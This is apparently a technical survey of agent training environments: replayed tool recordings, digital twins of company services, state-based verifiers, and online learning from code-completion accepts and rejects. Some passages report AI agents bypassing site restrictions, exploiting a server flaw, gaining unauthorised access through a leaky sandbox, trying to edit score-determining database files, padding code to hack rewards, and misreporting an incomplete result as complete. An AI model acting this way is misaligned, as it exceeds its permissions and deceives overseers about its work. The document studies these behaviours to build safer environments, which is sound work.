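Designers of recommendation systems met a similar problem when they wanted to test a new policy on old logs. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, go through a log of visitors, the article each one saw and whether they clicked. The new policy chooses an article for each visitor. If it chooses the one that the visitor really saw, the event counts, and otherwise the method skips it. After T matching events, the estimated click rate is

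V(π) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. On data from Yahoo's front page, the estimates agreed well with live tests.

For the estimate to be unbiased, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) assumes that the events are independent draws from the same distribution and that the old system chose every article uniformly at random. If the old system had instead shown football articles only to football fans, a new policy that showed football to everyone would score too high, because the method would count the fans' clicks and skip the visitors who weren't interested.

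Random choice is practical for selecting one article but impractical for a long task. With K equally likely articles, one event in K matches. If an agent had only two choices at each of 50 steps, a random log would contain its exact sequence about once in 10¹⁵ sessions (the coverage formula with q = 1/2). Deployed agents also don't choose their actions at random, and customers wouldn't want them to.

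Replaying a service's responses doesn't require random actions, because an exchange rate, for example, is the same whoever asks for it. The bias returns when a developer selects or scores rollouts by whether their requests matched the recording. Keeping only the rollouts without a miss favours rollouts that resemble the old agent's. Treating each miss as a failure during training has a similar effect, because it rewards the model for staying close to the recorded path even when another path is better.

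### What to do about a miss

| Response | Advantage | Problem for training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or return an error | Adds no false information | A reasonable request looks like a mistake |
| Call the live service | Gives a real answer | Costs, usage limits and side effects |
| Use a stateful emulator, a working imitation that remembers changes | Later answers reflect earlier writes | Somebody has to build it and check it |
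| Have a language model write an answer | Can answer anything | The answer may be plausible but wrong |

By default, NovaFabric's replay fails at the first request with no recorded response, and also if the agent leaves a recorded response unused. This suits a test better than a training run, where it would throw away most long rollouts, so Lu and colleagues return a tool error and let the agent continue.

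A live call gives an accurate answer only if the service is in the right state. In the invoice example, the replay program returned number 5021 without creating an invoice, so the real billing service will report that no such invoice exists. A live call that writes data could also charge a customer or send an email. NovaFabric therefore sorts calls by their effects and requires the operator's permission before running any that might change something. An emulator also lacks the right state unless it has handled the earlier writes, in which case it might as well answer every request.

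A language model is the most flexible fallback. StableToolBench tries the recording first, then the real service, and a language model last. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trains models on real requests and responses from more than 7,000 services so that they imitate the services better. Lu and colleagues let their model write an answer only when the recording contains a similar call, and they require it to refuse if the two calls differ in meaning. Of the answers it wrote in JSON, a standard data format, 0.65% were malformed, though a well-formed answer can still contain wrong facts.

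### MIRAGE and Chronicle

MIRAGE is a tool for testing software, and nobody has trained an agent with it. It puts a language model in place of a service that another program depends on. Zhang compared it with older methods on 110 scenarios from three small online systems. A response had the right structure if its status codes, field names and data types matched the real service's, and the right values if the content visible to the calling program was also correct.

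| Method | Right structure | Right structure and values |
|---|---|---|
| Record-and-replay | 11% | 0% |
| Rules extracted from the recordings | 13% | 1% |
| Closest recorded response, adapted to the request | 37% | 7% |
| Language model without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
| Language model with the source code | 99% | 93% |

In one scenario, a payment service declines charges above $100. The replay program approved a charge of $100.01 because the recording contained no declined payments.

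The 0% is weak evidence of how well replay works on ordinary requests, because Zhang deliberately wrote scenarios that the recordings didn't cover, and the recordings of two of the three systems contained no response content. The third method received real responses, so its 7% is a fairer measure of how badly recordings handle unfamiliar cases.

The 93% accuracy with source code is of limited use for training, because a developer who has the code can often run the service itself. Developers usually don't have the source code for other companies' services, where accuracy was 18%. Two stronger models fixed only 11 of the 90 failures. Giving the original model one example response for each type of request raised its accuracy to 40%, so even a small recording is valuable to a simulator.

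Cost also matters more in training than in testing. A request costs roughly 1.2 cents with the cheaper of two Claude models, based on Zhang's figures. At that price, 10,000 rollouts of 50 calls each would cost about $6,000. Each rollout would also spend at least 75 seconds waiting for answers.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes another testing tool, which replays some steps of a recorded run while others run live. In one of its incidents, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock and instead sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. To test a fix, Chronicle replays the model's original decision and then runs the new version of the trading tool, which should block the order.

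Chronicle's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code in all six incidents. A test that replayed every step failed on both versions, because it never ran the new code. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools. Chronicle's tests detected 51 of them, but 110 others made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have found them. The incidents were small and used simulated models, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would catch.

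A training environment could use the same division, running the agent's files and terminal live and replaying outside services from a recording. But Chronicle's matching wouldn't be enough. It returns the third recorded result for the third call to a tool, and stops if the number of calls differs from the recording. A policy in training will often call a tool more or fewer times than the original agent did.

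### Agents trained on recorded responses

In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct comparison of replay with live tools. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web. They had saved all the searches another agent made while writing the training questions, along with the results. During replay training, each of the model's searches returned the result of the most similar saved search, or an error if the similarity was 0.75 or lower out of a maximum of 1. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

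| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.6 |
| Older questions, live tools | 44.1 |
| New questions, replayed results | 46.3 |
| New questions, live tools | 48.7 |

Replay gave about 81% of the improvement that live tools gave on the same questions. Replay on the better questions also beat live tools on the older set, so question quality mattered too. Replay probably worked well here because the saved searches came from the agent that wrote the questions, so the store already held the evidence for most answers. Replay fell furthest behind on Peng and colleagues' own test, where it scored 15.2 and live tools scored 20.8, but that test has only 178 questions.

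Li, Xia and colleagues' fact-checking model also improved when trained with recorded tool results. After imitation training on 8,000 examples, it classified 59.6% of posts correctly. Reinforcement learning on another 2,000 raised this to 70.4%, while more imitation training on the same 2,000 raised it only to 59.8%. Using recordings cut the time per training example from 40.3 seconds to 6.5.

Loose matching worked much worse in a system with 1,185 tools. *CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on results taken from existing datasets of tool use. About half of the model's calls matched a saved call exactly, 17% received the result of a similar call, and the remaining 33% received any saved result for the same tool. In one case, the model asked for the weather in San Francisco and got the weather in San Jose. Reinforcement learning raised the score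 on 120 held-out examples from 0.756 to 0.779 at best, and the score stayed near 0.756 for most of training. Islam and colleagues attribute the small gain to poor matches.

Their reward may also have contributed. To avoid punishing the model for false data, they gave less weight to the final answer when the match was poor, and more to simple checks such as whether the tool names were valid. Those checks were easy to pass, so rollouts that got an arbitrary result for the same tool earned 0.81 on average, compared with 0.63 for rollouts with exact matches. The model could raise its reward by making requests that the store couldn't answer. Islam and colleagues don't report whether it learned to do so.

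TVCACHE runs a tool call for real whenever the result isn't in its cache, and rewards during training closely followed those without a cache. The median tool call was up to 6.9 times faster. In the setting with the largest speedup, only about 14% of calls matched the cache, so most of the time saved probably came from machines that TVCACHE had prepared in advance.

The stored responses in all four projects came from agents that researchers had run or from existing datasets, not from the traffic of a product with customers. The projects show that replay can make training cheaper with little loss in performance when the agent mostly looks things up, and the clearest successes involved almost no writes. No one has yet measured whether recorded production traffic makes an agent better at its real job.

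## Cloning company systems for agents to train in

A recording can't provide a good response once an agent changes something or makes a request that nobody made before. A working copy of the system can carry out the new request and keep the result. The copy can be a staging clone or a digital twin. A staging clone runs the company's real software on a copy of its data, usually with names and other sensitive details masked. A digital twin is separate software that imitates how a service responds.

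A staging clone behaves like the original without extra work, even in unusual cases, but developers can only clone software they can run themselves. That rules out online services such as Gmail and Slack, which have to be imitated. Some research environments come close to a staging clone by running real software on invented data. *TheAgentCompany*, as *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes it, simulates a small software firm with GitLab for code, Plane for project management, RocketChat for messages and ownCloud for files. Language models play the other employees. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) runs ServiceNow, GitLab and the business management system ERPNext in containers, and its verifiers check whether the agent succeeded by querying the running software.

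"Digital twin" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) use an agent's traces to build a "Digital-Twin MDP", an abstract model of the agent's reasoning in the form of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. They reduce the agent's observations and thoughts to a small set of states and actions, learn a policy over them, and use that policy to guide the agent via its prompt. Their twin doesn't copy any service, so an agent can't send requests to it.

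### Why not train on the live system

Agents make many mistakes in training. On a live system, a mistake can delete a customer's record or email a stranger, and the developer may be unable to undo it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

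These incidents happened in evaluations and internal use. Training would probably be riskier, because it involves far more attempts and reinforces whatever scores well. If evading a restriction leads to the right answer, the next update makes evasion more likely.

The rate of such incidents depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The test also ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate for office work is probably much lower.

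A clone only prevents such harm if it is actually isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, and found no other incidents as severe.

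A developer should test a clone's isolation from inside it, for example by trying to reach an outside address. Staging clones need extra care because the copied settings may include working email accounts or payment keys.

### Building a digital twin

**Interface.** The twin must accept the same requests as the real service and return responses in the same form. StrongDM, whose software manages access to other companies' services, built twins of the login service Okta, the ticket system Jira, Slack, and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the team gave coding agents each service's public documentation and had them write an imitation. The team aimed for full compatibility with the most popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to call the service.

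According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each twin with the live service until it stops finding differences. The company says such clones were always possible but used to cost too much. It runs thousands of scenarios per hour in them to test its own software, and hasn't reported using them to train a model.

**Permissions.** Real services refuse some requests, and an agent trained without refusals may never learn to expect them. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) imitates a company's support, personnel and office systems, with rules such as "only team owners can create private channels". Thirty of its 1,150 tasks are impossible because a tool is missing, a policy forbids the request, or something the task needs is unavailable. The best of the 14 models tested declined these tasks without side effects in only 53.9% of attempts.

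**Linked seed data.** Seed data is whatever the system contains when a rollout starts. A support case has to point to an existing customer, who has an email address and perhaps some orders. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 164 database tables, with an average of 1.7 links to other tables. Models often created orphaned records because they didn't look up what the records should link to. If the real service would reject such a record, the twin has to reject it too.

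Seed data also needs some of the flaws of real records. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online seller of computer parts, with conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and searches that return at most 10 results without warning that there are more. When asked for all of a product's November orders, GPT-5.2 got exactly 10, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

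**State changes.** One action in a company system can trigger others. Suppose that marking an employee as departed also closes their accounts and reassigns their tickets. *World of Workflows* (2026) studies such hidden effects by giving agents one of two kinds of observation:

o_tool = Resp(aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

o_audit = (o_tool, Δₜ)

Here aₜ is the action, sₜ₊₁ is the state of the system afterwards, Resp is the tool's reply, and Δₜ is a log of what changed. In the example, the reply might contain only a success message, while the log would also list the closed accounts and reassigned tickets. Deployed agents usually see only the reply, so a training environment should normally hide the log from the agent but let the verifier use it. If the twin leaves out the automatic changes, the agent cannot learn about them.

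**Snapshots and resets.** A snapshot is a saved copy of the system's state, and a reset restores it. Every rollout of a task must start from the same state. If one rollout refunds an order and the next starts with that order already refunded, their rewards aren't comparable. Cursor copies whole virtual machines for coding tasks, but for a twin it can be enough to copy the databases. The copies must all come from the same moment, or an email may mention a ticket that isn't in the ticket database.

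Mehta and colleagues give every rollout its own container, which keeps its orders, tickets and inventory until the rollout ends. They ran 16 rollouts for each of 1,000 training tasks, so one pass through the tasks needed 16,000 copies of the company.

### Checking the copy against the real service

*ClawsBench* gives the most detailed public account of this work. Li and colleagues built each of its five imitation services as a separate program with its own database. They recorded 169 pairs of requests and responses from real accounts between 19 and 27 March 2026, then compared the real responses with the imitations' at every level of nesting, checking field names, data types, the form of empty lists and the effects of writes. They turned the findings into 328 automated conformance tests, which check that an imitation still matches the real service.

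The 11 recurring classes of bugs, from most to least frequent, were:

| What differed | The error in the imitation |
|---|---|
| Reply to a change | Returned the whole record, where the real service returns a few fields |
| Missing values | Returned an empty field, where the real service omits it |
| Format options | Ignored that the fields depend on the format requested |
| Empty lists | Used the wrong structure |
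| Default values | Included fields that the real service leaves out |
| Items in a list | Gave full details, where the real service gives a shorter version |
| Types of record | Gave all types the same fields, although Gmail's built-in labels, for example, differ from users' own |
| Built-in items | Left out items that every real account has |
| Nested data | Flattened it or lost the inner fields |
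| Effects of a change | Put the record in the wrong state afterwards |
| Calculated fields | Stored a fixed value instead of calculating it |

Most of these errors are in the form of a response and matter mainly when the agent writes a script to read it. The most frequent bug, where the twin returns the whole record after every change, could also teach the agent to rely on the reply to check its work, when the real service would require a second request. Errors in what a request changes are probably worse for training, because the agent learns to expect results the real service wouldn't produce, and the verifier may reward those results.

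Li and colleagues also logged 65 quirks (surprising behaviours) in the real interfaces. Google Docs had the most, 16, although its interface has only three methods (types of request). The size of an interface is a poor guide to how hard it is to imitate.

The copies pass the tests but are incomplete. The Gmail twin has 62 methods but only 33 recorded pairs, so at least 29 methods had no real response to compare with. The Slack twin covers 45 of the real service's 83 methods. None of the five twins simulates usage limits, delays or several people working at once. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether simpler imitations would have produced different scores.

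Small signs that an environment is artificial can change what an agent does. The imitations displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. GPT-5.4 stopped because of it in 39 runs in the OpenClaw harness, but carried on as normal in Codex. In training, a warning like that could teach a model to ignore security messages.

Some agents also tried to bypass the interface by finding the database files and opening them directly. This would have let them read or change the data that determined their score, but file permissions blocked every such attempt in 7,224 trials. A training environment needs at least as much protection, because reinforcement learning would reward an attempt that worked.

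### One task and its verifier

In one EnterpriseOps-Gym task, the user asks the agent to check a support ticket about Windows Server 2022, attach the right article from a help database if it isn't already attached, and email the customer a proposed solution. Company policy requires the agent to label the article "suggested" if an automated search found it, "resolution" if it proved useful after the case was resolved, and "applied" otherwise.

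In the attempt that Malay and colleagues describe, the agent found the case and the right article. It attached the article with the label "resolution", although the article came from an automated search. The agent sent no email because the case didn't include the customer's address. The case did include a contact number, which the agent could have used to find the contact's record, then the user's account and then the address.

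The verifier ignores the agent's account of its work and runs queries on the final state of the database:

| Part of the database | What the verifier looks for | What the agent left there |
|---|---|---|
| Links between cases and articles | This case and article, labelled "suggested" | The same link, labelled "resolution" |
| Messages sent | A solution proposal for this case and article, sent to the customer's address | Nothing |

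Both checks fail. In EnterpriseOps-Gym an attempt passes only if every check does:

R = ∏_c 1[c(s_T)]

where s_T is the final state and each check c counts as 1 or 0. Tasks have 5.3 checks on average and up to 44. If the agent had corrected the label but still sent no email, its score would remain 0. An average over the two checks would give it 0.5, so reinforcement learning could tell that attempt from one that got both parts wrong. Malay and colleagues warn, however, that agents can pass easy checks while failing at the main job.

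Checking the final state lets the agent reach the result in any way, but the verifier can detect only what its queries cover. Neither query above checks the text of the email, so bad advice sent to the right address would pass. The queries would also miss copies sent to other customers. Other tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym have checks for such side effects. A more general safeguard is to compare the databases before and after the rollout and look for changes the task didn't require.

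*ClawsBench* goes further and gives negative scores for serious harm. Scores on its safety tasks range from −1 to 1, and an agent that does nothing gets 0. Forwarding confidential files scores lower than failing to finish. This scoring seems sensible as a training reward too, although an agent that fails often could learn that doing nothing is safest.

### Training in an imitation company

Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI report the clearest training results. Corecraft contains more than 2,500 records of 14 types, such as customers, orders and warranty policies, and agents use 23 tools to search and change them. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through the 1,000 tasks, then tested it on 150 other Corecraft tasks and on outside benchmarks.

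| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service conversations | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain on τ²-Bench Retail is the least surprising, since that test also involves customer service for a shop. Toolathlon is better evidence of transfer because its tasks include grading coursework and managing cloud software. The share of its 108 tasks that the model solved in all three runs also rose, from 9.3% to 17.6%.

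Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but they didn't train a second model in a simpler version, so the gains might have come from any training on long tasks with tools. They list that comparison as future work, including versions with synthetic tasks or fewer connections between records.

The reward also made little use of the simulated company's final state. A judging model read the agent's final response and calculated the share of expert-written criteria it met. An agent might therefore have received credit for wrongly saying it had processed a return. Querying the orders database would have prevented this.

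Training carried over least clearly to operations work. The trained model solved 13.3% of Toolathlon's monitoring and operations tasks and solved no single task in all three runs, though the category has only five tasks. Mehta and colleagues suggest that such skills may need their own environments. *StarHarness* (2026) describes two candidates. ITBench has 40 scenarios in which an agent uses alerts, logs and measurements to diagnose faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. AutomationBench has 100 finance tasks across 47 simulated business applications. *StarHarness* uses both to develop and test harnesses without changing the models.

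Most of these environments have so far served only for testing:

| Environment | What it runs | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft | Imitation of a computer parts seller | Training and testing, with transfer measured |
| ClawsBench | Imitations of five office services | Testing only |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Imitations of support, personnel and office systems | Testing only |
| World of Workflows | Company system with hidden automatic changes | Testing only |
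| TheAgentCompany | Real software with invented data | Testing only |
| ITBench | Kubernetes fault diagnosis | Testing models and harnesses |
| AutomationBench | 47 simulated business applications | Testing models and harnesses |
| Digital Twin Universe | Imitations of six online services | Testing StrongDM's software |

Training can probably still improve agents a lot. In March 2026, the best model on EnterpriseOps-Gym, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of tasks. Newer models have since replaced those results on Artificial Analysis's (2026) leaderboard. Human-written plans raised the scores of three weaker models by 14 to 35 percentage points, while adding irrelevant tools barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these tasks, learning to plan around company rules seems more important than learning to pick the right tool.

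### Drift and artificial data

A twin matches the real service as it was when the developer last compared them. Li and colleagues made their recordings within two weeks of their experiments, but a model may remain in use for many months after training. A single command runs their capture and comparison, so a developer could repeat both regularly and update the twin where the service has changed. None of these projects measured how quickly a twin becomes inaccurate without updates.

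Changes in company policy are harder to detect this way because the form of the responses stays the same. Suppose the company in the Windows Server task decides that agents should label every new article "applied". The old verifier would reward the wrong label. A developer could reduce the damage by stating the policy in the prompt and varying it between tasks, so the model learns to follow the current policy instead of memorising one.

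A developer can keep a staging clone current by installing each software update or making a new copy. Old tasks may then stop working, for example if a verifier queries a table that no longer exists.

Invented data can make tasks too easy. Willison shows a channel in StrongDM's imitation of Slack where new employees with consecutively numbered accounts post nearly identical greetings. That is good enough for testing access permissions, but it wouldn't prepare an agent to find a decision in years of real conversation. Experts designed the data for EnterpriseOps-Gym, but a task still involves only about 3,400 database rows on average. In a small database, a search for a surname may return only one person, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of several customers the user meant.

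Copied company records avoid this problem, but masking them can create another. If each system replaces a customer's name with a different substitute, the agent can't connect the customer's email to the right ticket. The masking program has to use the same substitute everywhere, including in free text and attachments. Someone may still be able to identify the customer from the remaining details.

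## Online learning from accepted and rejected code completions

Even a perfect clone of a company's systems has no real users. Code completion is the easiest place to learn from real users. The editor suggests a few characters or lines, and within seconds the programmer either presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing. In online reinforcement learning, a company repeatedly updates a deployed model using these reactions.

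### Learning from logged completions

In 2020, completion models usually learned from finished code. *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets* (Aye, Kim and Li, 2020) tested training them on suggestions that programmers at Facebook had accepted. The models predicted the next name in a program, such as a function or variable, so that the editor could put it at the top of a list. One training set contained about a million files of committed code, and another contained 3.4 million accepted suggestions.

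A transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) trained on committed code predicted 46.2% of the names in such code, but only 20.3% of the names that programmers chose from the completion list. Training on accepted suggestions raised the second figure to 33.1%. Training on recently edited files gave only 20.6%, so fresher data didn't explain the gain. The names programmers accepted were also 12% longer on average than names in code overall, and fewer were local variables.

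In an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions, programmers with the new model accepted 6.2% more suggestions per day (p = 0.04). With a simpler model that counts word sequences, the increase was 5.7% (p = 0.09). The evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest, because the analysis treated different days from the same programmer as independent. Accuracy also rose much less, from 31.2% to 35.3%, for a transformer that splits names into pieces, as current models do.

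Facebook's log contained only accepted suggestions, so the models couldn't learn from rejections. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes how the coding company Augment trained on more of what programmers do. Augment recorded the codebase and the state of the editor at regular intervals, along with changes to the text. It used these records to train a reward model, which scores completions, and then trained the completion model to produce completions that score well.

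Dong compares the improvement to doubling the model's size or using ten times as much fine-tuning data, although the accompanying chart's caption says twice as much data. Augment's later figures look more modest. In *Context beats modeling*, Shen and Agrawal (2025) credit the method with a 1.3% improvement on an internal benchmark, compared with 2.6% from showing the model the programmer's recent edits.

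Augment says it never trains on customers' proprietary code. It used its own developers' data and open-source work from users who had opted in. The drawback is that the model learns from people whose work may differ from that of most customers.

### A reward that allows silence

In 2025, Cursor trained its completion model, Tab, on live reactions from users. Whenever the programmer types or moves the cursor, Tab predicts their next edit, which may be elsewhere in the code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that there is often too little information to predict what the programmer will do next, and that Tab should then show nothing.

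An older solution is a separate filter that decides whether to show a suggestion. In 2022, GitHub Copilot's filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to make this decision, because Tab already has a much richer representation of the code.

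The reward makes this possible. Let p be the chance that the programmer accepts a suggestion, and t the lowest chance at which it is worth showing. The model gets 1 − t for an accepted suggestion, −t for a rejected one and 0 for silence. The expected reward for showing the suggestion is then

p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(−t) = p − t

This is positive only when p is greater than t. Cursor's example uses t = 0.25:

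| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for showing | Reward for silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0 | Show it |
| 10% | 0.10 × 0.75 − 0.90 × 0.25 = −0.15 | 0 | Stay silent |

The threshold applies to each suggestion, so the average accept rate will be higher than t. If half of all situations are like the first row and half like the second, a model that always makes a suggestion has an accept rate of 25%. A model that maximizes the reward makes suggestions only in situations like the first row, which raises its accept rate to 40%, but it gets a fifth fewer accepted suggestions.

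The right threshold depends on how much time a suggestion costs and saves. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive it as

P* = (V + L) / (W − E)

where V is the time needed to check the suggestion, L is the time spent waiting for it, W is the time needed to write the code by hand, and E is the time needed to edit an accepted suggestion. If checking takes 3 seconds, writing 15, editing 3 and there is no wait, P* is 3/12, or 25%. For a longer suggestion that takes 6 seconds to check and 12 to edit but would take 72 to write, P* is only 10%.

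These times are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict checking time from Copilot's logs. Still, the formula shows why a single threshold doesn't suit suggestions of every length. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere to make more suggestions, but Jackson and colleagues don't give its formula.

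### From reactions to new weights

Cursor updates Tab with a policy gradient. If s is the state of the codebase, a is Tab's response (possibly silence) and R is the reward, the average reward J changes with the model's weights θ as follows:

∇_θ J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)], with a drawn from π_θ(· | s)

The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make response a more probable given s. The weights move in that direction when the reward is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. Averaging these updates over many responses gives the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

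Suppose the model has only one possible suggestion and shows it with probability q, the logistic function of a single weight. The gradient is then q(1 − q)(p − t). With q = 0.5, it is 0.0375 in the first row of the table and −0.0375 in the second, so training makes the first suggestion more common and the second less common. When q is close to 0, so is the gradient. A model that has learned not to show suggestions in some situation therefore gets almost no evidence if programmers would now welcome one there.

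The formula requires on-policy data because it averages over the responses that the current model would give. If an update cuts the probability of a suggestion from 80% to 20%, the old log contains that suggestion four times as often as it should. The log also has no reactions to suggestions that only the new model makes. In Cursor's later post about Composer, Jackson and colleagues add that off-policy data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

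Cursor therefore has to deploy each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and record which suggestions users accept before it can calculate the next update to the weights. Deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests per day, so each cycle covers roughly 25 to 33 million requests, although many of them produce no suggestion.

Few companies have that much traffic. RLinf built an open-source version of the loop for the code editor extension Continue, which reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. But the project had too few users to train on, so a language model scored the completions. Training raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Since the same judging model supplied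 both the rewards and the test scores, the gain shows that the training loop works but not that programmers would prefer the new completions.

### Fewer interruptions

The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate is 28% higher. Users therefore accept about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main gain is that they see fewer unwanted ones.

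The new model shows 79 suggestions for every 100 that the old one showed. Cursor doesn't publish the accept rate itself, but if it was 30% before, users still accept about 30 suggestions and reject 49 instead of 70.

Filtering alone probably can't explain this. If a filter removed 21% of suggestions and users would have rejected all of those, the accept rate would rise by 27%. But real filters also remove some suggestions that users would have accepted. The one that Mozannar and colleagues tested on data from 535 Copilot users could hide 25% of suggestions, but users had accepted about 5% of those. So Tab's remaining suggestions probably got better too, or users paid more attention to them because there were fewer.

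JetBrains, another maker of code editors, tested separate filters, and its results show the more usual trade-off. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filters raised accept rates by 33–48% in three programming languages, but the share of code that came from completions fell by 10–14%. These falls could be due to chance because each group had at most 151 users.

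Cursor's post doesn't report how long the accepted suggestions were or how much of the accepted code users kept. It also doesn't compare the new model with a version trained without online learning, so other changes may have contributed to the gain.

### What the accept rate misses

GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible accept rate with Copilot. Its *The road to better completions* (2025) explains that this focus can favour many short, simple suggestions, and that the company added other measures in response to user feedback.

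Short suggestions are easier to get right. Suppose a model could suggest five lines, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. All five would be right 59% of the time, so the model would maximise its accept rate by offering one line at a time. Cursor's simplified reward would favour single lines even more strongly. The expected reward would be 0.59 − 0.25 = 0.34 for the full suggestion and 5 × (0.90 − 0.25) = 3.25 in total for five separate lines, although the programmer would have to press Tab five times to get the same code.

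Mozannar and colleagues found that a model trained to predict acceptance favored short suggestions. They used it to choose how much of the correct solution to suggest for each of 164 programming problems. When the prompt already included some of the code, the model chose at most the first fifth of the remaining solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it chose only the first token.

Acceptance also depends on timing. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that waiting before showing a suggestion raised the accept rate from 4.9% to 15.4%, and that adapting the delay to the user raised it to 18.6%. The three versions ran one after another, so other changes may have contributed, but the first increase is large. A rejection may therefore mean that good code was shown at a bad time. Such a rejection is useful feedback on when to withhold suggestions, but it is misleading as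 feedback on the code itself.

GitHub now also measures accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested code that users accept and keep. Its 2025 completion model raised this by 20% and the accept rate by 12%. The model also had 35% less delay, so better code may not account for the whole gain. Like Windsurf's count of kept lines, this measure favours longer code. In a case of reward hacking, an early version padded its code with comments during training until GitHub penalised unnecessary ones.

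### Using reactions to calibrate a grader

GitHub also has a model for next edit suggestions, which can change existing code as well as add to it. Its first version was trained on pull requests and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show only finished changes and include almost no cases where the right response is to do nothing. Training on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked much better, which fits Facebook's result.

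GitHub then used reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the grader, so the reward didn't come directly from users. Its A/B tests compared each 2025 release with the version before it. The last column multiplies the first two changes, and the Cursor figures are included for comparison.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | About +30% |
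| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | About 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | About −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | About +1% |

The last two GitHub releases closely resemble Cursor's, so a company can apparently make a model more selective without training it on live clicks. But the products and their starting points differ, and neither company has published a comparison of the two kinds of reward on the same model.

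In September 2026, GitHub replaced its separate models for completions, nearby edits and distant edits with a single model. In an example from VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026), a programmer writing a penguin-feeding program types "class Fa". The old completion model could only add to those letters and suggested "FastingPenguin", while the new one replaces "Fa" with "Fish".

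Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes training in which the model makes eight attempts at each task and a grader marks each attempt as a pass or fail. The update then compares attempts at the same task, which isn't possible with live completions.

Microsoft still uses users' reactions to calibrate the grader. An AI agent compared the grader's verdicts with whether users had accepted or rejected similar suggestions, then rewrote the grader's instructions. After 24 rounds, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer. Microsoft measured these improvements on the examples it used for calibration, so they could be smaller on new ones.

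Before training the model specifically for completions, Microsoft tried using it without the separate completion model, and users accepted 22% fewer suggestions. After further training and changes to the editor, users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions than with the two separate models, but this could be chance given how many measures Microsoft checked. Users may have accepted and kept slightly less code.

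How the editor displays suggestions can matter more than the model. Stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22% with no change to the model. A company that trains on dismissals should therefore keep the display fixed while it collects them, or it may mistake the effect of an editor change for an improvement in the model.

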